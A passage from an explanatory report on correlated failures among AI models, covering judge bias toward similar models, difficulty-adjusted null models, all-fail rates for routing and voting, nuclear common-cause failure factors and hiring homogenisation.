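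Kim and colleagues also estimated how agreement varied with the traits of the two models being compared. On Hugging Face, models from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.6 points more often than two average models, compared with 5.0 points on Hugging Face. Buying from two companies therefore added little variety on Helm, especially for a buyer who wanted two of the best models.

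### Judges that favour similar models

Shared mistakes also distort tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and compared the resulting scores with the true ones. Suppose the judge is wrong on 20 of 100 questions. A weaker model is wrong on 40, including those 20, and gives the judge's wrong answer on 15 of them. Its score is 75 instead of the true 60. A stronger model is wrong on only 10, all among the judge's 20, and gives the judge's wrong answer on 6. Its score is 86 instead of 90, because the judge marks it wrong on the 10 questions that only it gets right. Kim and colleagues found this pattern for each judge, and some judges especially inflated the scores of models from their own company.

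Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges graded 39 models' answers to open-ended questions without an answer key. The researchers measured similarity with CAPA, using multiple-choice versions of the questions. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflected ability, because models similar to a capable judge also tend to be capable. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and was statistically significant for all nine.

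In the most striking example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right on 71% of questions and a large Llama model to be right on 67%. Yet the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice versions, by 51% to 41%. The small Qwen model may have deserved part of its higher rating, because Goel and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned Qwen models did unusually well when they had to answer without options.

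Leaderboards often exclude the judge from the ranking so that it cannot favour itself. These results suggest that excluding the judge is not enough, since it may also favour a model from another company. Kim and colleagues propose checking each combination of judge and model on some questions with known answers.

Similarity also reduced what one model could learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two were less alike before training, even after allowing for the difference in their accuracy.

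### Mistakes that converge as models improve

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured CAPA between models from different developers within each group. On two benchmarks, the more accurate groups had more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in their regressions. If this continues, the most accurate models will be the least suited to checking one another, even though they are the ones people most want to use for it.

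Goel and colleagues looked for causes of the trend and found that it was steeper for instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, often on similar data. Architecture seemed to matter less. Two instruction-tuned Falcon models with different architectures, a transformer and a newer design called Mamba, had a CAPA of 0.11, while the Falcon transformer and a Llama transformer from another company had a CAPA of 0.17. This comparison involves only a few models, so it is weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

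They also sorted the questions by how many models answered them correctly. Average CAPA was about the same at every level of difficulty, rising slightly on the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not the main cause of the trend.

Errors in the answer key can also make models look similar. Suppose the key is wrong for 40 of 1,000 questions, and two excellent models answer all 40 correctly, so the evaluator marks those answers wrong. Each model also makes 40 real mistakes on the other 960 questions, independently of the other. The records then show 80 failures for each model, about 42 of them shared. Error consistency is 0.48, and the models give the same "wrong" answer on about 97% of the shared failures, almost entirely because both answered the 40 miskeyed questions correctly. As models improve, errors in the key make up more of their apparent mistakes, so similarity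 would seem to rise. None of the three corrections can detect this. The evaluator has to check the key, starting with the questions that the best models all get "wrong" in the same way.

### Forecasts and numerical estimates

Forecasting questions don't have this problem, because events settle the answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. He measured each forecast's signed error, which is the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no). The errors of the three pairs of models correlated at 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, and Spiro concludes that the models act as "a single oracle with noise". Because the models might have seen some outcomes in training, he repeated the calculation without the questions that all three had answered correctly and with extreme confidence.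 The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

These correlations are high, but signed errors would correlate far above zero even if the forecasts were unrelated, because both forecasters' errors include the same outcome and outcomes vary more than forecasts do. Suppose 40% of events happen and two forecasters give unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.22. The outcomes have a variance of 0.24 and each set of forecasts has a variance of about 0.05, so the errors correlate at 0.24/0.29, or 0.83. Spiro compares his figure with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters in earlier research, but a fair comparison would need people's individual forecasts on the same questions. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

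The high correlation still limits how much averaging the three forecasts can improve accuracy. Three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, according to the formula for effective votes given earlier.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for rough numerical estimates. Across 105 pairs of models, the two models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.83. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated that figure, and methods less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. The researchers also audited the answer key and flagged the answers to 5.5% of the questions as possibly wrong, but removing those questions made little difference.

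### Hard questions as an alternative explanation

All three corrections treat every question as equally hard. In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose 800 are easy and neither model ever misses them. The other 200 are hard, and each model independently misses each of them with probability one half. On average, each model is wrong on 100 questions and both are wrong on 200 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 50. These are the same numbers that gave an error consistency of 0.44. On the hard questions alone, the models match half the time, as expected if their errors are independent, and error consistency is zero. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect of varying difficulty for programs.

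In Jo and colleagues' work on the subjectivity of monoculture, the null model includes difficulty by way of item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each person taking a test and the properties of each question from the same set of results. In their version, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

P = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i).

Here θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is higher for easier questions, and a_i measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ, from the normal distribution, converts any number into a probability. For a model with θ = 1 on a question with a = 1, the probability of a correct answer is 98% if d is 1 and 16% if d is −2.

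The evaluator then scores each actual result as 1 or 0 and subtracts the predicted probability to get the residual. The correlation between two models' residuals is their residual correlation. In the coin-tossing example, the null model would predict success with probability 1 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones. The residuals on hard questions would be +0.5 or −0.5, independent between the models, so the residual correlation would be zero.

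In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues used answers from the same two leaderboards, with 72 models from Helm and 451 from Hugging Face. They compared four baselines: Kim and colleagues' baseline, Goel and colleagues' baseline, item response theory with every question equally hard, and item response theory with a separate difficulty for each question. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the last baseline could also account for tempting wrong answers. The models looked strongly correlated under the first three baselines, but most of the excess correlation disappeared under the fourth, and the correlation between some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

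*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a smaller analysis for the website Future Shock, found a similar result. The median CAPA among hundreds of models was 0.50, but the median residual correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.02. Only about 4% of the possible pairs had answered enough of the same questions to be compared. In a new test of ten models on 1,500 questions, a small positive dependence between model families remained after the adjustment.

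### Why a uniform population hides its similarity

Jo and colleagues' second experiment shows why it may be wrong to conclude from the first that most of the monoculture in earlier studies was just shared difficulty. The null model infers which questions are hard from the same models whose similarity is in dispute.

Suppose an evaluator tests ten copies of one model. On every question, either all ten are right or all ten are wrong. The null model can fit these results perfectly by rating each question as extremely easy or extremely hard. The residuals are then zero, so they don't reveal that the models are copies. Now suppose the evaluator replaces seven of the copies with unrelated models of similar ability, and all seven correctly answer a question that the copies get wrong. The null model would predict about a 70% chance of success on that question, and all three remaining copies would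 fall short of the prediction.

Jo and colleagues found this pattern on Helm. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the residual correlations were little more than noise, though the models probably shared much of their design and training data. As they added models from other companies, correlations appeared among the same OpenAI models. The random forests described earlier behaved the same way. The estimates put many questions at the extremes of difficulty when the population was uniform, and spread them out when it was more varied.

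An even clearer case comes from the study of numerical estimates, which compared repeated answers from one model with that model's own average for each question. The deviations from that average correlated at between −0.01 and 0.03. By that standard, the model's answers are independent of one another, even though they all have the same bias on each question.

Jo and colleagues also prove that the estimates are more stable when the sample of models and questions is more varied. If the models or the questions are too alike, very different combinations of ability and difficulty fit the results almost equally well.

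### A null model that explains anything

Adding difficulty made the null model more flexible. An evaluator could go further and give each language model several kinds of ability, since some may be better at mathematics and others at law. Jo and colleagues prove that this process has no natural stopping point, because for any set of results, some null model exists under which the systems are independent.

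If we sort questions by exactly which models answer them correctly, every model's result is certain within each kind of question. Learning A's result then adds nothing to what is already known about B's, so the results are independent within each kind. Three models produce at most eight kinds, one of which is "A and B fail, C succeeds", and m models need at most 2^m. A null model with this many kinds would treat even two identical copies as independent, attributing their shared mistakes to questions that are hard for both.

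Jo and colleagues fitted less extreme null models with up to 64 dimensions of ability, and the residual correlations still shrank towards zero as they added dimensions. Helm has only 72 language models, so 64 dimensions is almost one for each. A residual correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence of independence unless the null model is simple and there are other reasons to include what it contains.

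Their guidelines say the evaluator should first justify which models and questions to include, with attention to who built the models and how, and which similarities the null model may account for. For example, an evaluator might let the null model account for strong models succeeding together and all models struggling with hard questions, but measure the effects of common training data. If reasonable null models then give different results, the evaluator should look for the reason.

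Jo and colleagues fitted a null model with two dimensions of ability to examine their own conflicting results. On Helm, the models lined up along a single dimension that closely followed overall accuracy. This could happen if difficulty explained everything, but also if the models were too alike for the data to show anything else, so Jo and colleagues left the question open. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that matched their families and contributors. The clusters had little to do with accuracy and did not correspond to strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues therefore conclude that some real monoculture exists there.

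### Difficulty measured from outside

Researchers can avoid the circular reasoning by estimating difficulty from something other than the models under test. Kohli's study of nine judges used questions with answers from 100 people each, and treated disagreement among those people as a sign of difficulty. Kohli divided the questions into three levels of difficulty and shuffled each model's failures among questions of the same level. This preserves the effect of difficulty but removes any other connection between the models' failures. After shuffling, the average correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way accounts for only a small part of the correlation.

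Kohli also simulated the votes of nine independent judges with the same error patterns at each level of difficulty. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real majority. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall from the independent ideal, or 13.5% when Kohli used ten levels instead of three. These figures may understate the role of difficulty, because the questions that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for language models.

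*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, instead uses other models to measure difficulty. Its three strongest judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, come from different companies. Each correctly picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers estimated difficulty from a group of smaller open-weight models. Adjusting for it changed the average correlation among all six leading models in the study from 0.465 to 0.467 on one dataset and from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

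| Study | Source of the difficulty estimates | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues | The models under test | Mostly strong correlation | Much weaker, sometimes slightly negative |
| Zinner | The models under test | CAPA of 0.50 | Residual correlation of −0.02 |
| Kohli | 100 people per question | Correlation of 0.39 | Difficulty alone gives 0.06 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Smaller models | Correlation of 0.465 | Correlation of 0.467 |

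The pattern in the table is what we would expect from Jo and colleagues' second experiment. Difficulty explains most of the similarity when it is estimated from the errors of the models under test, but very little when it is estimated from other models' errors. This doesn't settle the dispute, because those other models may be poor guides to what the tested models find hard. The errors of the leading models and the smaller ones correlated at only 0.07, so the smaller models' failures were almost useless for predicting which questions the leading models would miss. Some questions may be hard only for very capable systems, perhaps because the questions such systems still miss are unusually subtle or have a wrong answer in the key. The leading models may instead make similar errors because the companies train them in similar ways. Hossain and colleagues say that their experiment does not identify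 the cause.

### How often models fail together, and why

Much of this dispute disappears once we separate how often the systems fail together from whether their common origin is the reason. The models in the coin-tossing example have no common origin, but they fail together on 5% of questions, rather than the 1% expected if their failures were independent. If a bank uses one model to check the other, the checker will be wrong half the time when the first is wrong, whatever the cause. The bank can therefore count joint failures on the questions its customers ask, without choosing a null model.

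Pairs of models with very different error correlations can also fail together at similar rates. In Hossain and colleagues' study, leading models from different companies had correlated errors (0.42), while the errors of a leading model and a smaller one were almost uncorrelated (0.07). The leading models were wrong on 11% of cases on average, and the smaller ones on 34%. Given these averages and correlations, two leading models would both be wrong on about 5.3% of cases, and a leading model and a smaller one on about 4.8%. The rates are close because the smaller model makes many more mistakes, which offsets most of the benefit of the lower correlation.

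The right remedy depends on the cause. If the bank's two models fail on the same questions because they share a base model, replacing one could help. If some questions are hard for every available model, a third model will miss them too, and the bank would do better to send those questions to a person or check the answers against its own records.

An evaluator can look for the effect of a common origin by comparing related and unrelated pairs of models on the same questions. Difficulty affects both kinds of pair, so it can't easily explain a difference between them. Kim and colleagues' figures for Hugging Face allow a rough comparison. When both models were wrong, the average pair agreed about 30 percentage points more than chance, and a common developer and a common architecture each added 7 or 8 points. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model, differing only in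 random seed. The judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. On one of the study's datasets, though, models from the same family were slightly less correlated than models from different families.

These comparisons can detect the effect of a shared origin only if some pairs of models share it and others don't. If every model in the sample learned from largely the same web pages, there is no unrelated pair to compare against, and the evaluator can't distinguish the effect of those pages from the difficulty of the questions. As with the random forests, the evaluator then needs to compare the models with a different kind of participant, such as a human expert or a rule-based program.

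## Estimating how often every system fails at once

If a bank can pass a customer's question from one AI assistant to another, it fails the customer only when every assistant gets the question wrong. The bank therefore needs to know how often that happens, which is the all-fail rate. Most studies instead report correlations between pairs of systems, which do not determine the all-fail rate when there are three or more systems.

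Suppose systems A, B and C each fail on 10% of questions, and every pair fails together on 2%. The correlation between any two failure records is (0.02 − 0.10²)/(0.10 × 0.90), or 0.11. At least two patterns of failure fit these figures:

| Outcome | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No system fails | 76% | 74% |
| Only A fails | 6% | 8% |
| Only B fails | 6% | 8% |
| Only C fails | 6% | 8% |
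| Only A and B fail | 2% | 0% |
| Only A and C fail | 2% | 0% |
| Only B and C fail | 2% | 0% |
| All three fail | 0% | 2% |

In pattern 1, a different pair of systems fails on each of three kinds of difficult question. In pattern 2, all three systems fail on one kind of question and otherwise fail only one at a time. An evaluator who compared the systems two at a time would get the same results in both cases. From these results alone, the all-fail rate could be anything from 0% to 2%. It can't be higher because all three systems can't fail together more often than any two of them do.

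The better pattern for the bank depends on how it uses the systems. If it can recognise a correct answer, it would prefer pattern 1, in which at least one system is always right. If it takes a majority vote, it would prefer pattern 2, because at least two systems fail on only 2% of questions, compared with 6% in pattern 1.

### The effective number of votes

The formula that Kohli used to turn nine judges into 2.18 effective votes also depends only on pairwise correlations. It comes from the variance of an average. If n scores each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent scores has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when

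m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For the three systems above, the formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.11), or 2.45 votes, in both patterns. This correctly describes the average. The number of failures per question has a variance of 0.33 in both patterns, compared with 0.27 for three independent systems.

Treating the group as 2.45 independent systems gives the wrong rate of simultaneous failure. The estimate would be 0.10^2.45, or 0.35%, of questions, but the true figure is 0% in one pattern and 2% in the other. The formula also doesn't determine how well a majority vote works, since the vote fails three times as often in pattern 1 as in the other. It is most useful for estimating how much of the noise will cancel out when numerical estimates, such as forecasts, are averaged.

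### A ceiling on routing and voting

Chen (2026) measured the all-fail rate directly in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, using 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models were wrong on the same 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems, or 5.2%.

No router, which chooses a model for each question, could have answered those 17 problems correctly. Nor could a majority vote, or a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and passes on the questions it seems unsure about. The accuracy of any scheme that returns one of its members' answers is at most

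1 − all-fail rate,

which is 94.8% here. The best single model scored 83.6%, so such a scheme could add at most 11.2 percentage points. The ceiling does not apply to schemes that produce a new answer. If one model estimates 90 and another 110, both are wrong when the answer is 100, but their average is right.

Chen also used the pairwise results to predict how often all 67 models would be wrong on the same problem. The calculation gives each model a hidden score on each problem, drawn from a joint normal distribution, and counts the model as wrong if its score falls below a cutoff. Chen set the cutoffs to match each model's error rate and the correlations between scores to match how often each pair was wrong together. The prediction was 2.3% of the problems, or about 8 of the 330, fewer than half of the 17 observed. A different statistical model, in which extreme scores are more likely to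 occur together, predicted 2.6%.

An evaluator can easily exaggerate this gap by using the wrong correlation. The hidden scores had an average correlation of 0.78, but the average for the models' right-or-wrong records was only 0.53, because reducing a score to right or wrong discards information. When Chen put 0.53 into a simpler version of the calculation, the predicted all-fail rate fell to 0.16%, and the observed rate was 32 times that. With the correct figure of 0.78, the same version predicted 2.1%.

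Chen attributes the remaining gap to questions that every model fails. Suppose 5% of questions are like this and each model independently fails 20% of the rest. Two models then both fail on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2², or 8.8%, of questions. Three all fail on 5.8%, and ten on barely more than 5%. Adding models cannot bring the rate below 5%, but a calculation based on normally distributed scores predicts that it will keep falling towards zero. The error should therefore grow with the number of models. With the simpler calculation, the ratio of observed to predicted all-fail rates in Chen's data rose from 1.0 for pairs of models to about 2.5 for the full set.

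The 95% confidence interval for the all-fail rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, because it rests on only 17 problems. Some of the 17 may also be due to errors in the answer key, or to correct answers in a format the marking program didn't recognise. The best score of 83.6% is surprisingly low for a benchmark that Chen elsewhere lists as "saturated", meaning that models have little room to improve on it.

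### Code, science and multiple choice

Chen repeated the measurement on difficult programming problems and graduate-level science questions:

| Task | Questions | Best single model | Ceiling | All models wrong (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% (3.0% to 8.1%) |
| Programming | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% (2.6% to 17.6%) |
| Science, multiple choice | 130 | 84.6% | 100% | 0% (0% to 3%) |
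| Science, free response | 79 | 77% | 87.3% | 12.7% (6.2% to 22.0%) |

The programming result comes from only 18 models and five problems that all of them failed. The full pairwise calculation predicts about three such problems, and chance could easily explain the difference between three and five.

The science results are more informative because Chen used 79 of the same questions in both formats. In multiple-choice form, each of these questions was answered correctly by at least one model, but when the models had to answer without seeing the options, they all got the same ten wrong. A panel of five language models marked the free responses, so errors that the judges share could affect the count of ten.

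Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 52 models picked at random among four options, the chance of all of them being wrong would be 0.75^52, or about one in three million. In a large group, at least one model will nearly always pick the right letter, even if none could answer the question without guessing. A multiple-choice test can therefore make the all-fail rate look close to zero when it isn't. Customers who write to a bank don't supply four options, so the bank should measure the rate on open-ended questions.

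### What combining models gained

Reaching the ceiling requires knowing which model is right on each question. Chen tested this with 15 models on a mix of easier benchmarks, where the best model scored 92.3% and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%. A simple router trained on the wording of the questions captured about 9% of the possible gain, and the confidence interval included zero. Two other routers, both more sophisticated, did worse than always using the best model. A fourth router, GPT-5-mini, read each question and a description of each model's strengths, and chose the best overall model every time. Chen concludes that when the best models disagree, the wording of a question gives little indication of which model will get it right.

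Majority voting was usually less accurate than a group's best model alone, since two weaker models can outvote a stronger one that is right. Chen tried all 455 groups of three models from the 15, and the vote scored on average 2 percentage points below the group's best member on the easier benchmarks and 10 points below on a harder one.

Voting did better when Chen matched the models for accuracy. On the harder benchmark, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average, with a range of 1 to 5 points depending on how Chen split the data. On mathematics, the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant. Cascades can save money even when they don't raise the best available accuracy. A cascade from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.8 was 11.4 points more accurate than sending the same share of questions to Opus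 at random.

A buyer can use the all-fail rate to see in advance that a router isn't worth building. The low end of the confidence interval is the right figure for this because it favours the router. On mathematics it was 3.0%, so even on favourable assumptions no router could exceed 97.0% accuracy. An operator worried about safety should use the high end, 8.1%.

### What a test without joint failures establishes

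Suppose the regulator asks all ten assistants 1,000 questions and at least one assistant answers each question correctly. The all-fail rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no all-fail event in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For n = 1,000, the limit p is 0.30%, and in general it is close to 3/n. If the assistants receive a million questions a year, the test is compatible with about 3,000 questions a year that all ten get wrong. A single all-fail event among the 1,000 questions would raise the limit to 0.47%, and two would raise it to 0.63%.

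The trials must be independent and resemble the questions that customers ask. If the 1,000 questions are 100 questions in ten wordings each, and the wording never changes whether the assistants fail, then n is 100 and the limit is 3%. The calculation also doesn't account for an opponent who searches for a question that makes all ten assistants fail.

If the three systems described earlier, which each fail on 1% of inputs, failed independently, all three would fail together on one input in a million. But 1,000 questions without an all-fail event support only an upper limit of 0.30%, which is 3,000 times higher. Any estimate below that limit depends on the assumption of independence.

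Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, explain why testing cannot justify that assumption where it matters most. They worked at NASA, where engineers wanted aircraft controls with less than one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, more than a million years, before failing. Testing ten copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years.

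Testing would still take too long if engineers fixed faults as they found them and extrapolated the improvement in reliability. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli estimated that programmers would have to remove about 17 faults to reach the required reliability. Finding the last of these would take 42 years, even with tests running 1,000 times faster than normal operation.

If three separately written versions of a program failed independently, engineers could test each one to a modest level of reliability and calculate how often a majority vote among them would be wrong.

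If the versions don't fail independently, engineers have to measure how often they fail together. The vote fails whenever any two versions fail, so each pair must fail together less often than the target failure rate for the whole system. Measuring a rate that low takes as long as testing the whole system would.

Even a very long test could wrongly suggest that failures are independent. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if failures were independent, any given pair would fail together once in ten billion hours. If joint failures actually occurred once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of producing none. Engineers who took this as evidence of independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

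Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments on extremely reliable systems can refute independence but cannot confirm it. A system whose joint failures are common enough to observe, as they were in Knight and Leveson's experiment, isn't extremely reliable. If joint failures are too rare to observe, the experiment can't distinguish independence from a weak dependence that would still invalidate the calculation.

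Faster computers have relaxed this limit for small programs. A program that handles 10,000 inputs a second can process three billion in three and a half days, enough to support a claim of at most one failure in a billion inputs. The evaluator still needs a reliable way to check every output and a set of inputs that occur in the same proportions as in real use. Language models are limited more by the shortage of questions with known answers. Stanford's Helm leaderboard had 14,042 questions in Kim and colleagues' study. Even if at least one model answered each question correctly, that would show only that the all-fail rate is below about 0.02%. Supporting a claim of one in a million would require three million questions.

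### The beta factor in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have to estimate the risk that several safety components fail together, even though such events are rare. Their simplest tool is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that they attribute to a common cause. If a component fails with probability Q, the probability that all n components in a group fail is approximately

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^n.

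Suppose each of three pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and β is 2%. The first term is one in 50,000, and the second is about one in a billion. Almost all the risk comes from the common cause, so adding a fourth pump would barely reduce it. An analyst who assumed the pumps were independent would get an estimate about 20,000 times too low.

The formula assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a manual for reliability software, explains. For larger groups, analysts usually replace β with several numbers called alpha factors. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, define these as

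α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m),

where m is the number of components in the group and n_k is the number of failure events in which exactly k of them failed.

Alpha factors distinguish the two patterns at the start of this section. In pattern 1, at least one system fails on 24% of questions, and exactly two fail on 6%, so α_2 is 25% and α_3 is zero. In pattern 2, at least one system fails on 26% of questions, and all three fail on 2%, so α_2 is zero and α_3 is 7.7%. An evaluator of AI systems could publish these figures from the same records used to calculate correlations.

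The nuclear estimates come from a database of operating events that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). For failures to start in pairs of motor-driven pumps, α_2 is 1.07%, so out of 10,000 failure events, about 107 would involve both pumps and 9,893 only one. Those events would include 10,107 pump failures, 214 of them in pairs, so the beta factor is about 2.1%.

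The figure depends on the cause of the failure. For the same pumps, α_2 is 1.5% for design errors, 1.9% for human errors and 3.5% for environmental causes such as debris or extreme temperatures. These are equivalent to beta factors of about 3% to 7%. If debris stopped one pump, the other is more likely to fail too than the overall average suggests.

Few simultaneous failures are on record for any one type of component, so analysts start with an estimate based on a broader set of records and update it with the records for that type. The starting estimate can greatly affect the result. When Ma and colleagues replaced a general starting estimate with ones for specific types of component, the final alpha factors for pumps and generators fell by 10% to 70%.

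The data are also becoming scarcer. The database contains 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001, but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. The whole group failed in only two of those 13. Ma and colleagues warn that estimation will become increasingly difficult and may require a new method. From 1997 to 2020, the whole group failed in 69 of 405 events (17%), so assuming that every common cause disables the whole group would often overstate the damage.

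### Digital controls and failures without a known probability

Records of worn or blocked pumps are a poor guide to failures in digital controls. Redundant channels often run the same software, and a design fault can stay hidden until unusual conditions trigger it in all of them. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which its staff use to review such systems, states that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026) still describes producing reliable estimates for digital components as a challenge.

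Reviewers therefore concentrate on the consequences. A company that wants to install a digital safety system must identify how a shared fault could disable it, and then show either that the plant could cope, that the company has adequately prevented the fault, or that the fault would add little risk. To measure the added risk, the company can set the probability of the shared failure to 1 and recalculate how often the reactor core would be damaged and how often a large early release of radioactivity would occur. If core damage increases by less than one in a million per year, and large early releases by less than one in ten million per year, the NRC does not treat the failure as significant to risk, and standard design and testing are enough.

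Suppose a plant needs its digital system only after an event that happens once in 10,000 years, and operators have a separate manual control that fails once in 200 uses. Analysts can assume that the digital system always fails, so they don't have to estimate the probability of the software fault. Core damage would then occur once in two million years, which is within the first limit. Without the manual control, it would occur once in 10,000 years, a hundred times more often than the limit allows.

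If the risk is significant and the company cannot show that other measures are adequate, it must provide a diverse backup, meaning one that the same fault is unlikely to disable. The backup can be a different automatic system or a manual control that operators have time to use. Until May 2023, NRC policy required a diverse backup whenever a shared failure could disable a safety function. The newer policy lets companies use risk calculations to argue that they don't need one. It still requires independent displays and manual controls for the most critical functions, unless the company can show that another design is equally safe.

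Reviewers still rely on engineering judgement to decide whether the backup is independent. They check whether it shares software, power, networks or other resources with the main system. The NRC has a method for scoring how diverse a design is, but its guidance says that nobody has benchmarked the method and that a score alone cannot justify a design.

The banking regulator could use the same approach for model M. It could assume that M gives wrong answers in all eight products on the same day, then ask each bank how it would find out, how many customers would be affected, and whether its staff could take over.

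## Checking whether the same people are rejected everywhere

In hiring, lending and university admissions, decision systems judge people, and a person rejected by one system may then be judged by another. Two groups of employers can reject the same number of applications but do very different harm. The rejections in one group may be spread over many people, most of whom find work elsewhere, while every employer in the other group rejects the same people.

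Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call the second pattern outcome homogenisation. The basic measure is the systemic rejection rate, the share of people whom every system they meet rejects. This is the all-fail rate with people in place of questions. It rises whenever systems become stricter, so Bommasani and colleagues divide it by the rate that independent decisions would produce:

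H = systemic rejection rate / (r_1 × r_2 × … × r_k),

where r_i is the share of people whom system i rejects. If H is 1, universal rejection is as common as independence predicts, and if H is above 1, it is more common.

Suppose 100 people apply to the same three employers, which reject 60, 50 and 40 of them. If the employers decided independently, we would expect 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%, of the applicants to get no offer. If 30 people get no offer, H, the observed rate divided by the expected rate, is 0.30/0.12, or 2.5.

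The highest possible H depends on how strict the employers are, so H is a poor guide for comparing markets. Three identical employers have an H of 100 (0.1/0.001) if each rejects 10% of applicants, but only about 1.2 (0.9/0.729) if each rejects 90%. Evaluators should therefore publish the observed and expected rates along with H.

If nobody can track individuals across employers, an evaluator can calculate a version of H for groups. Suppose three employers each reject 60% of one group and 40% of another group of equal size. Multiplying the three rejection rates gives 0.216 for the first group and 0.064 for the second, which average 0.14. If rejections were independent across the whole population, the figure would be 0.125, so H is 0.14 / 0.125 = 1.12. All three employers have the same large bias, but H is close to 1 because they may still reject different members of the disadvantaged group.

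### Rejections that qualifications explain

Some people should expect rejection everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of someone who applies to work as a lawyer without having passed the bar exam. Suppose ten law firms each reject half of their applicants. One applicant in five has not passed the exam, and all ten firms reject those people. Each firm also rejects 37.5% of the others, independently. About 20% of applicants then get no offer, compared with the 0.1% predicted by 0.5^10, so H is about 200 even if the firms share no software. If H is calculated separately for applicants who have passed the exam and those who haven't, it is 1 for each group.

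A study can allow for this by grouping people by their qualifications and calculating the expected rate within each group. The measure of qualifications should come from outside the systems under test. The choice of measure also needs to be justified, because Jo and colleagues proved that a null model can explain away any agreement if it adjusts for enough. For example, grouping law applicants by whether they passed the bar exam is reasonable, but grouping them by university would hide a shared mistake if all the firms overrate graduates of a few universities.

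Researchers can also check whether systems fail together because some cases are harder, by giving the same cases to a different kind of judge, such as human experts. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of commercial systems for text, images and speech, which all succeeded or all failed on the same cases more often than their accuracy predicted. The study also compared three image classifiers with two dermatologists on 656 pictures of skin lesions. On darker skin, the classifiers were all right or all wrong more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, but on lighter skin this happened slightly less often than independence predicts. If the pictures of darker skin had been harder to diagnose, the dermatologists should have shown a similar difference, and they did not. The comparison is limited because it included only two dermatologists.

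### Three million applicants and one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the first study to follow applicants across many employers that use one vendor's algorithms. The vendor, pymetrics, screens people with online games. The study covers 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

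Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications got this result. Bommasani and colleagues count this result as a rejection, because an employer with thousands of applications is unlikely to look at these again.

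Besides a vendor, these positions share applicant data and, in some cases, models. The company stores each applicant's game results and reuses them for any application in the next 330 days. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer, so anyone who applied to two employers with the same model would get the same score from both, though very few people did.

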